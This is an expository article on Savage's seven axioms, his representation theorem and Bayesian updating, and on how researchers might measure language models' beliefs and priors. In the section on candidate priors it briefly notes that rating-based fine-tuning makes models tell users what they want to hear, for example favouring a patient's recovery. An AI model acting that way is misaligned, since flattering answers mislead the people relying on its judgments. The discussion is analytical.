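# Large language models, Savage's axioms and Bayesian coherence

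## Savage's axioms and Bayesian updating

Savage's axioms are seven conditions on choice under uncertainty that the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet all seven chooses as if they assigned probabilities to the possible states of the world and a numerical value, or utility, to each outcome, then picked the option with the highest average utility. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, report that scholars regard the theorem as the most convincing justification of Bayesian decision-making, in which probabilities express a person's degrees of belief and Bayes' rule determines how evidence changes them.

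Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make forecasts and advise on decisions, and researchers have begun to test them against the same standard. They ask whether one set of probabilities and one set of values could account for all of a model's answers. Decision theorists call this coherence. Coherent answers can still be wrong. For example, someone who feels sure that it will snow in Cairo tomorrow, and bets accordingly, can satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

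*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) traces the two older lines of work that Savage combined. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which he would accept either side of a bet on it. Such prices protect him from a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, if and only if they obey the rules of probability. This argument takes the value of money as given. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery with known odds, and derived utilities from choices. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from choices, without assuming either.

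### An omelet in Savage's terms

Savage's own example is a small kitchen decision. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth lies unbroken on the table. It may be rotten. The cook can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, list the results:

| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If the sixth egg is rotten |
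|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Each column is a state of the world. Exactly one state is true, but the cook does not know which. Each cell is a consequence, and each row is an act, which assigns a consequence to every state.

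Suppose the cook's utilities are 10 for a six-egg omelet, 9 for the same omelet with a saucer to wash, 8 for a five-egg omelet, 7 for a five-egg omelet with either a saucer to wash or a good egg wasted, and 0 for no omelet. Let *p* be the cook's probability that the egg is good. The subjective expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the cook's own probabilities. This is 10*p* for breaking the egg into the bowl, 9*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + 2*p* for breaking it into the saucer, and 7*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − *p* for throwing it away. The cook should therefore use the bowl if *p* is above 7/8, throw the egg away if *p* is below 1/3, and use the saucer in between.

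Savage's theorem goes in the opposite direction, deriving probabilities and utilities from choices. The omelet example alone is too small for this. If a cook breaks the egg into the bowl, we can infer that *p* is above 7/8 only if the utilities are the ones just listed, because other utilities would change the threshold. As Gaifman and Liu observe, a finite set of events usually constrains the probabilities and utilities without determining them. Savage therefore requires preferences over a far larger set of acts, which includes every function from states to consequences. *Great Expectations. Part I* describes this as a rather strong assumption that the theorem needs.

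Some of the extra acts are constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. The cook must therefore rank an act that yields a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu object that an agent would have to weigh a miracle on a par with ordinary possibilities. They prove that two constant acts of unequal value are enough if each act has only finitely many consequences.

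### The seven axioms

*f* ≽ *g* means that the agent finds act *f* at least as good as act *g*, *f* ≻ *g* that the agent strictly prefers *f*, and *f* ∼ *g* that the agent is indifferent between them. An event is a set of states. The act *f E h* gives what *f* gives if event *E* occurs and what *h* gives if it does not. Similarly, *x E y* is a bet that gives consequence *x* if *E* occurs and *y* otherwise. Comparing two consequences means comparing the constant acts that yield them.

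Under P1, the ordering axiom, *f* ≽ *g* or *g* ≽ *f* for all acts *f* and *g*, and if *f* ≽ *g* and *g* ≽ *h*, then *f* ≽ *h*.

P1 rules out circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. It also rules out leaving two acts unranked, though an agent may be indifferent between them.

Under P2, the sure-thing principle, *f E h* ≽ *g E h* if and only if *f E k* ≽ *g E k*, for all acts *h* and *k*.

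P2 requires that where two acts give the same consequence, that consequence not affect the choice between them. Pawitan and Lee illustrate this with a race between horses A, B and C. Suppose a bettor prefers a ticket paying $100 if A wins to one paying $100 if B wins. If both tickets are changed to pay $100 if C wins as well, they still differ only when A or B wins, so the bettor must still prefer the ticket with A on it. In the Allais and Ellsberg problems, which are puzzles about lotteries and urns, many people violate P2 by reversing their preference when the shared consequence changes.

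The sure-thing principle takes its name from Savage's story of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy it. Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used this idea informally to motivate both P2 and P3. P2 itself concerns four acts, while the businessman has only two.

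P3, state-independence. For every event *E* that is not null, *x* ≽ *y* if and only if *x E h* ≽ *y E h*.

An event is null if the agent never cares which consequences occur in it. P3 requires the agent's preference between two consequences to be the same in every event that is not null. This rules out preferring an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun, unless the consequences are redescribed as staying dry and seeing comfortably. Redescription does not always work. Pawitan and Lee mention health insurance, where the value of money to a person changes with the person's health. They also show that an event can be null even if the agent knows it is likely. If a man does not care what happens to his wealth after his death, every event in which he dies is null.

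Under P4, comparative probability, if *x* ≻ *y* and *x′* ≻ *y′*, then *x A y* ≽ *x B y* if and only if *x′ A y′* ≽ *x′ B y′*.

Savage's axiom P4 requires that the choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. A bettor who picks horse B when the prize is $100 but horse A when it is $200 violates P4. Without this axiom, we could not infer from a bet which event the bettor thinks more likely, because a different prize could lead to a different choice.

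P5, non-triviality. *x* ≻ *y* for some pair of consequences.

This axiom excludes an agent who is indifferent to everything. Such an agent would satisfy the other axioms, and any probabilities would fit its choices.

Under P6, small-event continuity, if *f* ≻ *g*, then for every consequence *x* one can divide the states into finitely many events *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ such that *x E*ᵢ *f* ≻ *g* and *f* ≻ *x E*ᵢ *g* for every *i*.

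Savage's axiom P6 requires that, whenever an agent strictly prefers one act to another, the possible states can be divided into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence on that event alone would not reverse or remove the preference. This rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad consequences. For example, an agent who prefers $10 to $5, but would take the $5 if the $10 came with any chance of death, however small, violates P6.

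P6 also rules out a finite set of states. Suppose the set were finite, and let *s* be the least likely non-null state. A bet on *s* is better than a bet on nothing, so P6 requires a division of the states into pieces that are each less likely than *s*. No such division exists, because at least one piece must contain a non-null state, and that piece is at least as likely as *s*. Including an endless series of coin tosses in the description of the states would supply pieces as unlikely as needed, but it would also make the set of states infinite.

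No experiment with a finite number of questions can check P6, because confirming it would require finding a suitable division of the states for every pair of acts, and refuting it would require showing that every possible division fails for some pair. Experiments on people or language models can provide evidence about the other axioms, or about substitutes for P6. Abdellaoui and Wakker offer two weaker substitutes that hold in some finite cases, such as a few equally likely states with only two prizes.

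P7 is the dominance axiom. If *f* ≽ *g*(*s*) given *E* for every state *s* in *E*, then *f* ≽ *g* given *E*. The same holds with both preferences reversed.

Here *g*(*s*) is the consequence of *g* in state *s*, treated as a constant act, and "given *E*" means that the acts being compared agree outside *E*. An agent violates P7 by ranking a gamble above an act that is at least as good as every prize the gamble could yield. The axiom is needed only for acts with infinitely many consequences. Pawitan and Lee note that it makes P3 redundant in the full list.

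### The theorem and the route to it

Savage's theorem is a representation theorem, a proof that choices obey certain axioms exactly when some probability and utility function reproduce them. Preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are a probability measure *P* on events and a bounded, non-constant utility function *U* on consequences such that

*f* ≽ *g* if and only if the average of *U*(*f*(*s*)) under *P* is at least the average of *U*(*g*(*s*)) under *P*.

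The measure *P* is unique. The function *U* is unique up to its zero point and unit, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, doesn't change any choice. *P* is also convex-ranged, which means that an event of probability 0.3, for example, contains events of every probability from 0 to 0.3.

Savage's *P* is finitely additive, which means that if no two of a finite number of events can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Standard probability theory extends this rule to infinite sequences of events, but Savage saw no argument that rationality demands the extension. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* shows that, without it, an act can have the same expected utility as another that is better in every state. If the states are *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on without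 end, convex range implies that each has probability zero, because a single state has no smaller parts. Suppose one act has utility 1 in every state and another has utility 1 + 1/*n* in state *s*ₙ. The first thousand states together have probability zero, so the difference in expected utility is at most 1/1,000. The same argument works for the first million states, or any finite number, so the difference must be zero. This cannot happen with a finite number of states that each have positive probability, so it is a defect of the idealisation and has little bearing on experiments.

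The proof constructs the numbers in stages, starting with bets. Event *A* is defined as at least as likely as event *B* if the agent finds winning a prize on *A* at least as good as winning the same prize on *B*. P4 ensures that the size of the prize doesn't affect this ranking. P1 makes the ranking complete and transitive, and P2 ensures that adding the same event to both *A* and *B* doesn't change their order, provided the added event is disjoint from both.

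A ranking can obey all these rules even though no assignment of numerical probabilities reproduces it. Gaifman and Liu cite a counterexample from 1959 with only five states. P6 rules out such cases. It allows the whole set of states to be cut into two equally likely halves, each half into two equally likely quarters, and so on. MIT's lecture notes *Decision Making under Uncertainty* show how to measure any event against these pieces. After six rounds of halving, there are 64 pieces, each with probability 1/64. If the agent finds event *B* at least as likely as 49 pieces together, but less likely than 50, then the probability of *B* lies between 49/64 and 50/64, or roughly between 0.766 and 0.781. Further halving narrows the interval, in the limit, to a single number, which is 0.77 in the notes' example.

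The last step uses probability to measure utility. The best consequence is assigned utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The utility of a consequence *x* between them is the probability of an event *E* chosen so that the agent is indifferent between getting *x* for certain and a bet that pays the best consequence if *E* occurs and the worst if it does not. The cook above, with utilities of 10, 8 and 0, would be indifferent between a certain five-egg omelet and an 80 percent chance of a six-egg one with no omelet otherwise. Savage completed this step by converting acts into lotteries and applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Abdellaoui and Wakker show that this is unnecessary by deriving expected utility directly from the preferences.

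The agent chooses *as if* it held *P* and *U*, but this does not describe what goes on inside it, and Pawitan and Lee stress that it need not be aware of either. *P* is also unique only if we assume that utilities do not vary with the state. Without that assumption, other pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the same choices.

### From conditional preference to conditioning

P2 also makes it possible to define preference conditional on an event. The natural way to compare *f* with *g* on the supposition that *E* occurs is to give both acts the same consequences *h* outside *E*, and then compare *f E h* with *g E h*. This makes sense only if the choice of *h* does not matter, which is exactly the condition P2 imposes. So *f* ≽ *g* given *E* means *f E h* ≽ *g E h*, for any *h*.

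The businessman's reasoning follows in two steps. Let *f* be buying and *g* not buying, and suppose *f* ≽ *g* both given *E* and given not-*E*. Since *f* ≽ *g* given *E*, taking *f* as the common part outside *E* gives *f* ≽ *g E f*. Since *f* ≽ *g* given not-*E*, taking *g* as the common part on *E* gives *g E f* ≽ *g*. It follows from P1 that *f* ≽ *g*.

Conditional probability appears as soon as expected utilities are written out. In the difference between the expected utility of *f E h* and that of *g E h*, everything outside *E* cancels. What remains is a sum over the states in *E*, with each state weighted by its original probability. Dividing by *P*(*E*), which is positive if *E* is not null, leaves the sign of the difference alone and turns the weights into probabilities that add up to 1:

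*P*(*A* given *E*) = *P*(*A* and *E*) / *P*(*E*).

An agent who satisfies the axioms therefore compares acts given *E* as if by expected utility with these conditional probabilities.

A preference given *E* is a preference that the agent has now, between acts that differ only if *E* occurs. It does not guarantee what the agent will prefer later, after learning that *E* has occurred. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, makes this point about expected utility theory in general. The theory's basic form does not include time, so to apply it to a sequence of decisions, economists must add assumptions about how preferences at different moments relate. The usual assumption is dynamic consistency, which requires that if a course of action looks best in advance for the case that *E* occurs, it still looks best once *E* has occurred.

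An urn like Siniscalchi's shows why dynamic consistency leads to Bayes' rule. It holds 40 amber balls, 30 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball and tells the bettor whether it is green. If it is not, the bettor chooses between a ticket that pays $10 on amber and one that pays $12 on blue. Suppose the bettor values money in proportion to its amount. Before the bettor hears anything, the plan to take amber is worth 10 × 40/90, or $4.44, and the plan to take blue is worth 12 × 30/90, or $4.00, so the bettor plans to take amber. After learning that the ball is not green, a bettor who conditions gives amber a probability of 4/7 and blue 3/7. The tickets are then worth $5.71 and $5.14, so the bettor still prefers amber. A bettor who instead considered the two colours equally likely would value the tickets at $5 and $6 and switch to blue. Conditioning preserves the ratio of 40 to 30 between amber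 and blue. With any other ratio, some pair of stakes would make the later choice contradict the earlier plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. They prove the general version of the urn argument, which is that if an expected-utility maximiser adopts a new probability measure after each non-null event, dynamic consistency requires that measure to be the Bayesian update. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, had formally derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together, using both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, the condition that after *E* has occurred the agent ignores what the acts would have yielded had it not. *Conservative Updating* (2021) states the standard result that expected-utility preferences after every event, together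 with dynamic consistency and consequentialism, are necessary and sufficient for updating by Bayes' rule. Recent statistical work still starts from this result, as in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026), where conditioning is the unique dynamically consistent update.

The result does not cover events to which the agent had given probability zero, because dynamic consistency places no restriction on beliefs after such events. *Inertial Updating* (2023) counts this as a major drawback of the standard model. An agent could satisfy P1 to P7 on Monday and again on Tuesday with unrelated probabilities without breaking any of Savage's axioms. So if an experiment finds that an agent does not update by Bayes' rule, the agent has violated dynamic consistency or consequentialism, or its preferences were not of the expected-utility form to begin with.

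### Bayes' rule and the coin-bias rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for conditional probability, rearranged for the common case in which a person knows how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

*P*(*H* given *E*) = *P*(*E* given *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*).

*P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the probability after it. In the example of the sixth egg, suppose the cook thinks one egg in ten is rotten, and that 80 percent of rotten eggs and 5 percent of good ones float in water. Before breaking the egg, the cook drops it into a glass of water, and it floats. The probability that an egg is rotten and floats is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that it is good and floats is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The total probability that it floats is 0.125, so the posterior probability that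 the egg is rotten is 0.08/0.125 = 0.64.

With the utilities given earlier, the evidence changes the decision. When the probability of a good egg was 0.9, the bowl had the highest expected utility, at 9.0 against 8.8 for the saucer. At the updated probability of 0.36, the bowl's expected utility is 3.6, the saucer's is 7.72 and that of throwing the egg away is 7.64, so the cook should use the saucer.

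Many experiments on updating use a coin of unknown bias, because there the correct answer has a simple formula. Let *θ* be the coin's chance of landing heads. Savage's framework treats a fixed unknown quantity like *θ* in the same way as a random event, so the agent can have a prior over its possible values. A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), in which the density at *θ* is proportional to *θ*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *θ*)^(*b*−1). Now the coin lands heads *h* times in *n* independent flips. The likelihood of that record is proportional to *θ*^*h* × (1 − *θ*)^(*n*−*h*). Multiplying prior by likelihood just adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution, Beta(*a* + *h*, *b* + *n* − *h*). Its average is the predicted chance of heads on the next flip:

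(*a* + *h*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The numbers *a* and *b* act like counts of heads and tails from imaginary earlier flips. A Beta(1, 1) prior spreads belief evenly over all biases, and after 7 heads in 10 flips it gives heads a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67, on the next flip. A Beta(50, 50) prior represents a firm expectation that the coin is close to fair, and after the same 10 flips it gives 57/110, or about 0.52. Both answers are Bayesian, so an experimenter must know or assume the prior to judge a single prediction. With a series of predictions, the experimenter can instead check whether any single pair of values *a* and *b* fits them all. The formula depends on the numbers of heads and tails but not their order, so an agent that follows it makes the same prediction after any sequence of seven heads and three tails.

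### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next, given the context, which is all the text so far, including any instructions that a developer or user has placed before the question. A sampling routine then draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce "bet on A" in one sample and "bet on B" in another. A temperature setting controls how widely the draws spread, and at zero the routine always takes the most probable token. The context also changes between conversations, and earlier messages, different wording or a different order of options can all shift the distribution, even though the network's trained parameters stay the same. Reasoning models, which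 write out intermediate steps before they answer, can vary further because the routine samples those steps as well.

A language model assigns probabilities to text, so a researcher applying Savage's framework has to decide how these relate to preferences and beliefs. If a model picks bet A in 70 samples out of 100, that could count as a strict preference for A with some noise, or as something close to indifference, and P1 does not determine which. To measure a belief about rain, the researcher can ask the model to state a probability, or ask whether it will rain and use the probability of the token "yes". The two numbers may differ.

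## When the prior implied by choices is a real belief

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) describes a man whose wife is about to have an operation that half of patients survive. Someone offers him a choice between winning $100 if she lives and winning $100 if a fair coin lands heads. He thinks the two events are equally likely, but he would probably bet on his wife's survival, because money would mean little to him if she died.

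Savage defines "more likely" through such bets, so in his theory the husband gives his wife better than even odds, even though the husband doesn't believe this.

Savage replied that the difficulty was serious and that he would accept it until something better was found. He also had a partial defence: redescribe the consequences, as with the umbrella and sunglasses, so that having $100 and a living wife is one consequence and having $100 as a widower is another. But the theorem needs constant acts, so the husband must now rank an act that gives him a living wife even in the state where the operation kills her. Savage was prepared to contemplate a woman who dies in the medical sense and returns to her husband in good health. Gaifman and Liu objected to the same kind of miracle in the omelet example.

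### Trading probability against utility

The husband's case is an instance of something general. Let *u*(*x*, *s*) be the utility of consequence *x* in state *s*, so that utility may depend on the state. The expected utility of an act *f* is then

EU(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*), *s*),

where the sum runs over all states. Now choose any positive factor *k*(*s*) for each state. Multiply each state's probability by its factor, and divide the results by their total, *K* = Σ *k*(*s*)*P*(*s*), so that they again add up to 1. Then divide all the utilities in each state by that state's factor. The factors cancel:

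Σ [*k*(*s*)*P*(*s*)/*K*] × [*u*(*f*(*s*), *s*)/*k*(*s*)] = EU(*f*)/*K*.

Since *K* is the same for every act, the ranking of acts does not change, so we cannot use choices between acts to distinguish the old probabilities and utilities from the new ones.

Suppose the husband's probabilities for his wife's survival and death are (0.5, 0.5), and that a dollar is worth three units of utility to him if she lives and one if she dies. The bet on his wife is worth 0.5 × 300 = 150. The bet on the coin pays half the time in either state, so it is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100) = 100. Rescaling by factors of (3, 1) changes the probabilities to (0.75, 0.25) and makes a dollar worth one unit in both states. The bets are then worth 75 and 50, half their previous values, so the husband still bets on his wife.

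Savage's theorem yields the second description, with its probability of 0.75, because its utility function must be the same in every state. None of the seven axioms reveals the mistake. The husband satisfies P3, since he prefers more money to less whether or not his wife lives, and he satisfies P4, since the ratio of three to one holds for prizes of any size. His grief alone does not affect his bets, because making every consequence in one state worse by a fixed amount lowers the expected utility of all acts equally.

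The two descriptions also lead to different probabilities after new evidence. Suppose an alarm sounds during the operation, as it does in 20 percent of operations that patients survive and 80 percent of those they don't. Starting from 0.5, Bayes' rule gives a survival probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20. Starting from 0.75, it gives 0.15/(0.15 + 0.20), or about 0.43. The husband still makes the same choice under both descriptions. He switches to the coin because the bet on his wife is now worth 60 against the coin's 70 under the first description, and about 43 against 50 under the second. However much more evidence arrives, the odds of survival in the second description remain three times those in the first.

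Which description we use makes no difference to predicting the husband's bets, but it matters a great deal to a relative who uses those bets to judge the patient's chances.

### What counts as the same prize

The uniqueness of *P* in Savage's theorem therefore rests on the convention that the utility of a consequence does not vary with the state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that even an agent who seems to respect this convention can do so in more than one way. In their example, a trader values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between winning a dollar in state 1 and winning a dollar in state 2. A researcher who treats a dollar as the constant prize concludes that the trader gives each state a probability of 0.5. But a dollar buys 100 yen in state 1 and 150 in state 2, so the trader is also indifferent between 100 yen in state 1 and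 150 yen in state 2. A researcher who treats a yen as the constant prize therefore gets probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Both analyses satisfy the axioms, and the trader's choices give no reason to treat dollars rather than yen as the constant prize.

One way out is to consider cases where the agent can influence which state occurs. Suppose the husband can pay for a better surgeon, who raises his wife's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.6. The total *K* in the derivation above is then 2 with the first surgeon but 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2 with the second. The rescaling no longer divides the expected utilities of all his options by the same number, so it can reverse his preference between surgeons. His choice of surgeon therefore gives us information that we can't get from his bets.

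*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) rejects the view, held by many decision theorists, that the problem is solvable only in cases like this. It also rejects the view that the problem affects all models of belief equally. But Baccelli's earlier *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (2017) concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. For example, we might ask the husband how much more he would value $100 with his wife alive than $100 without her. He may well have an answer, but nobody can offer him a choice between the two.

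### Conditioning on a convenient prior

The argument for Bayesian updating in the urn example was that conditioning keeps an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans, which came from the agent's own probabilities. If someone applies Bayes' rule to probabilities they do not hold, the axioms give no reason to trust or act on the result.

Statisticians often choose a prior for convenience, such as Beta(1, 1) for a coin of unknown bias. After 8 heads in 10 flips, this prior gives heads a probability of 9/12, or 0.75, on the next flip. But suppose the coin came from the statistician's own purse, and she is confident that it is nearly fair, as described by Beta(100, 100). Her prediction should then be 108/210, or about 0.51. If she reports 0.75 anyway and therefore pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads, her own beliefs imply an average loss of about 19 cents.

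Her arithmetic is correct with either prior, but her answers to other questions can reveal which one she holds. Under Beta(1, 1), the first two flips match with probability 2/3, because the side that lands first has a 2/3 chance of landing again. Under Beta(100, 100), they match with probability 101/201, just over half. Beta(1, 1) also gives only a 20 percent chance that the coin's bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, while Beta(100, 100) gives more than 99 percent. Probably no one who has handled ordinary coins would accept the Beta(1, 1) answers for one of them.

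Researchers who recover an implied prior from a language model's coin-flip predictions learn which formula fits those predictions, but not whether the model also relies on that prior elsewhere. The model may have learned the Beta(1, 1) formula from textbooks and may apply it whenever a prompt mentions a series of flips.

### Real beliefs and "as if" beliefs

Even if utility does not vary with the state and the agent uses the same prior throughout, philosophers disagree about whether the probabilities in Savage's theorem are the agent's degrees of belief or only numbers that reproduce its choices.

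Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, provided the agent combines them with utilities by a different rule. Zynda's example converts each probability *p* into a degree of belief *b* = 9*p* + 1, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two events that cannot both occur, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.5, get degrees of 3.25 and 5.5. The event that one or the other occurs gets 7.75, although the two degrees add up to 8.75. An agent who subtracts 1 from each degree before using it to weight utilities makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser. To say that the agent really has probabilities, we therefore need another reason to prefer that description, such as its simplicity.

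Zynda's scale from 1 to 10 keeps every event in the same order of likelihood, so it is plausibly just a change of units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes an account of when two such representations are equivalent. A change of units can't turn an equality into an inequality, so it can't reconcile the two descriptions of Aumann's husband, one of which makes survival and death equally likely while the other makes survival three times as likely as death.

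Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, raise a more basic objection. They observe that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximiser, is struck on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how to, yet still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but they no longer describe what he believes and wants.

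Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a Holmes requires adding an assumption to the theorem, namely that beliefs, desires and preferences cannot be so completely disconnected. If this is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. People who know that cockroaches are harmless will leave the room to avoid touching one, and people give in to temptations they know are against their interests. If the assumption is instead a stipulation about what "degree of belief" means, Meacham and Weisberg find the resulting view uninteresting, because it would be true by definition but would no longer concern the confidence we ordinarily attribute to people.

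Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that an agent could have beliefs without preferences. They described a Zen monk who is indifferent to everything that might happen but still thinks some things are more likely than others. Savage's axiom P5 excludes the monk from the theory. Eriksson and Hájek suggested treating degree of belief as a basic concept that doesn't need to be defined through preferences.

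Many economists are content with the "as if" reading because they want to predict choices, and the theorem's numbers let them do that. They can accept everything Meacham and Weisberg say about Holmes. The objections are also compatible with treating choices as evidence of belief. If a woman bets on the Broncos, the most likely explanation is usually that she expects them to win. We can infer this because we know roughly how she values money and how people decide. We know much less about how a language model values money or makes decisions.

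### Three candidates for a model's prior

Suppose a researcher wants to know what probability a model assigns to a bridge opening on time. When the prompt asks for a yes or no, the token "yes" might have a probability of 0.85. When asked for a number, the model might write "70 percent". When offered bets, it might prefer a bet on the bridge to a lottery with a 55 percent chance of the same prize, but not to one with a 60 percent chance. The researcher then has three candidate priors for the same event, and each could be coherent with the model's other answers to the same type of question.

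Each measurement also picks up something besides belief. The probability of "yes" depends on how often people write "yes" after a question in that form. The stated percentage is also text, so it may follow human habits such as rounding. Choices depend on utilities as well as probabilities, which brings back Aumann's problem. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that fine-tuning on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If a patient asks a model to bet on whether the patient will recover, the model might choose recovery because raters rewarded encouraging answers. A researcher who assumed that utility does not vary with the state would mistake this for optimism about the disease.

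Experimenters get people to report probabilities honestly by paying them according to their accuracy. One standard method, based on the Brier score, pays a person who states probability *x* 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 79 cents by saying so, which is the most any report can earn, and only 75 cents by claiming 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model cannot receive the payment, and might not care about money even if it could. They add that it is not clear whether models have preferences, and that models' behaviour is too limited to reconstruct beliefs from.

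The point about limited behaviour has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks with software tools and make many choices along the way. A bet that exists only in a prompt still pays the model nothing. Developers can give a score real consequences by using it as a reward in training, but training changes the network and so may change the beliefs the researcher wanted to measure.

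### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

Because behaviour is a poor guide, Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the network. Researchers can read all of a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, and can change them to observe the effect. A common tool is the probe, a small separate program used to predict from some of these activations whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for calling what a probe finds belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

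Accuracy means that the probe's readings should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong could not do this. A probe can still score well for the wrong reasons. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

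Coherence here covers more than the laws of probability. The measured belief should stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should add up to 1. However, many things other than belief are coherent in this sense, so a probe could pass these tests by tracking whether sentences are true in some particular fictional world.

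The uniformity requirement is that a single decoding method must work across subjects, so that a probe built on sentences about cities also works for sentences about numbers or job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as partly a convenience for researchers, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that no simple probe would find. They report weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false sentences about cities differed between affirmative and negative sentences.

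The criterion of use requires the model to rely on the representation when it decides what to write. This criterion is the closest to Savage because it ties belief to action. Suppose a prompt describes someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model recommends the umbrella, but switches to the newspaper after a researcher changes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the representation probably functioned as a belief. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version of this test, in which they altered activations and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. A general test is much harder, because a model trying to inform and one trying to deceive would use the same belief in opposite ways.

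The convenient prior, Beta(1, 1), can fail the uniformity criterion. Suppose a model's predictions fit this prior whenever a prompt lists coin flips, but it gives even odds on the toss before a football match, whatever the last ten tosses were. The prior then looks more like a formula the model applies to one kind of exercise than a belief about coins.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require an internal representation, and they leave open whether any model has one that meets their standards. If none does, they think it would not be very helpful to describe models as having beliefs.

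### Whether there are beliefs to elicit

Some people object to saying that language models have beliefs at all. In January 2026 the computer scientist Jessica Hullman published *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a short dialogue more or less as overheard at a research talk. The speaker has given language models medical decisions and is using their reported beliefs to infer their utility functions. A listener objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker answers that human beliefs aren't clearly stable either, that they change with how people are asked, and that the beliefs people report don't necessarily explain their decisions. The listener replies that people can believe things, whereas models are just patterns of activation. When the speaker suggests "subjective distributions" instead, the listener objects that "subjective" implies someone who has experiences.

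The listener's last point concerns consciousness, which plays no part in Savage's theory. The remark about patterns of activation resembles an older argument, that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein think this argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth partly because this helped them reproduce. A network might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. The comparison shows only that models could have beliefs.

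The speaker's comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because if human reports are also unreliable, we should be cautious about both. The speaker's method works only if the reported number is the one that guides the decision. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of a disease and recommends treatment. If it acted on that number, it must value treating a sick patient at more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, the harm of treating a healthy one. If it instead acted on a probability of 60 percent, the ratio need only exceed 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. We would then have set the minimum ratio 3.5 times too high, and calling the reported number a "subjective distribution" would not correct the error.

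### Which agent the axioms apply to

Savage's axioms are conditions on the preferences of a single agent. It is usually obvious who the agent is when a person makes the choices, but when a language model makes them, the agent could be the trained network in every context it might receive, the network in one assigned role, or the network in a single conversation.

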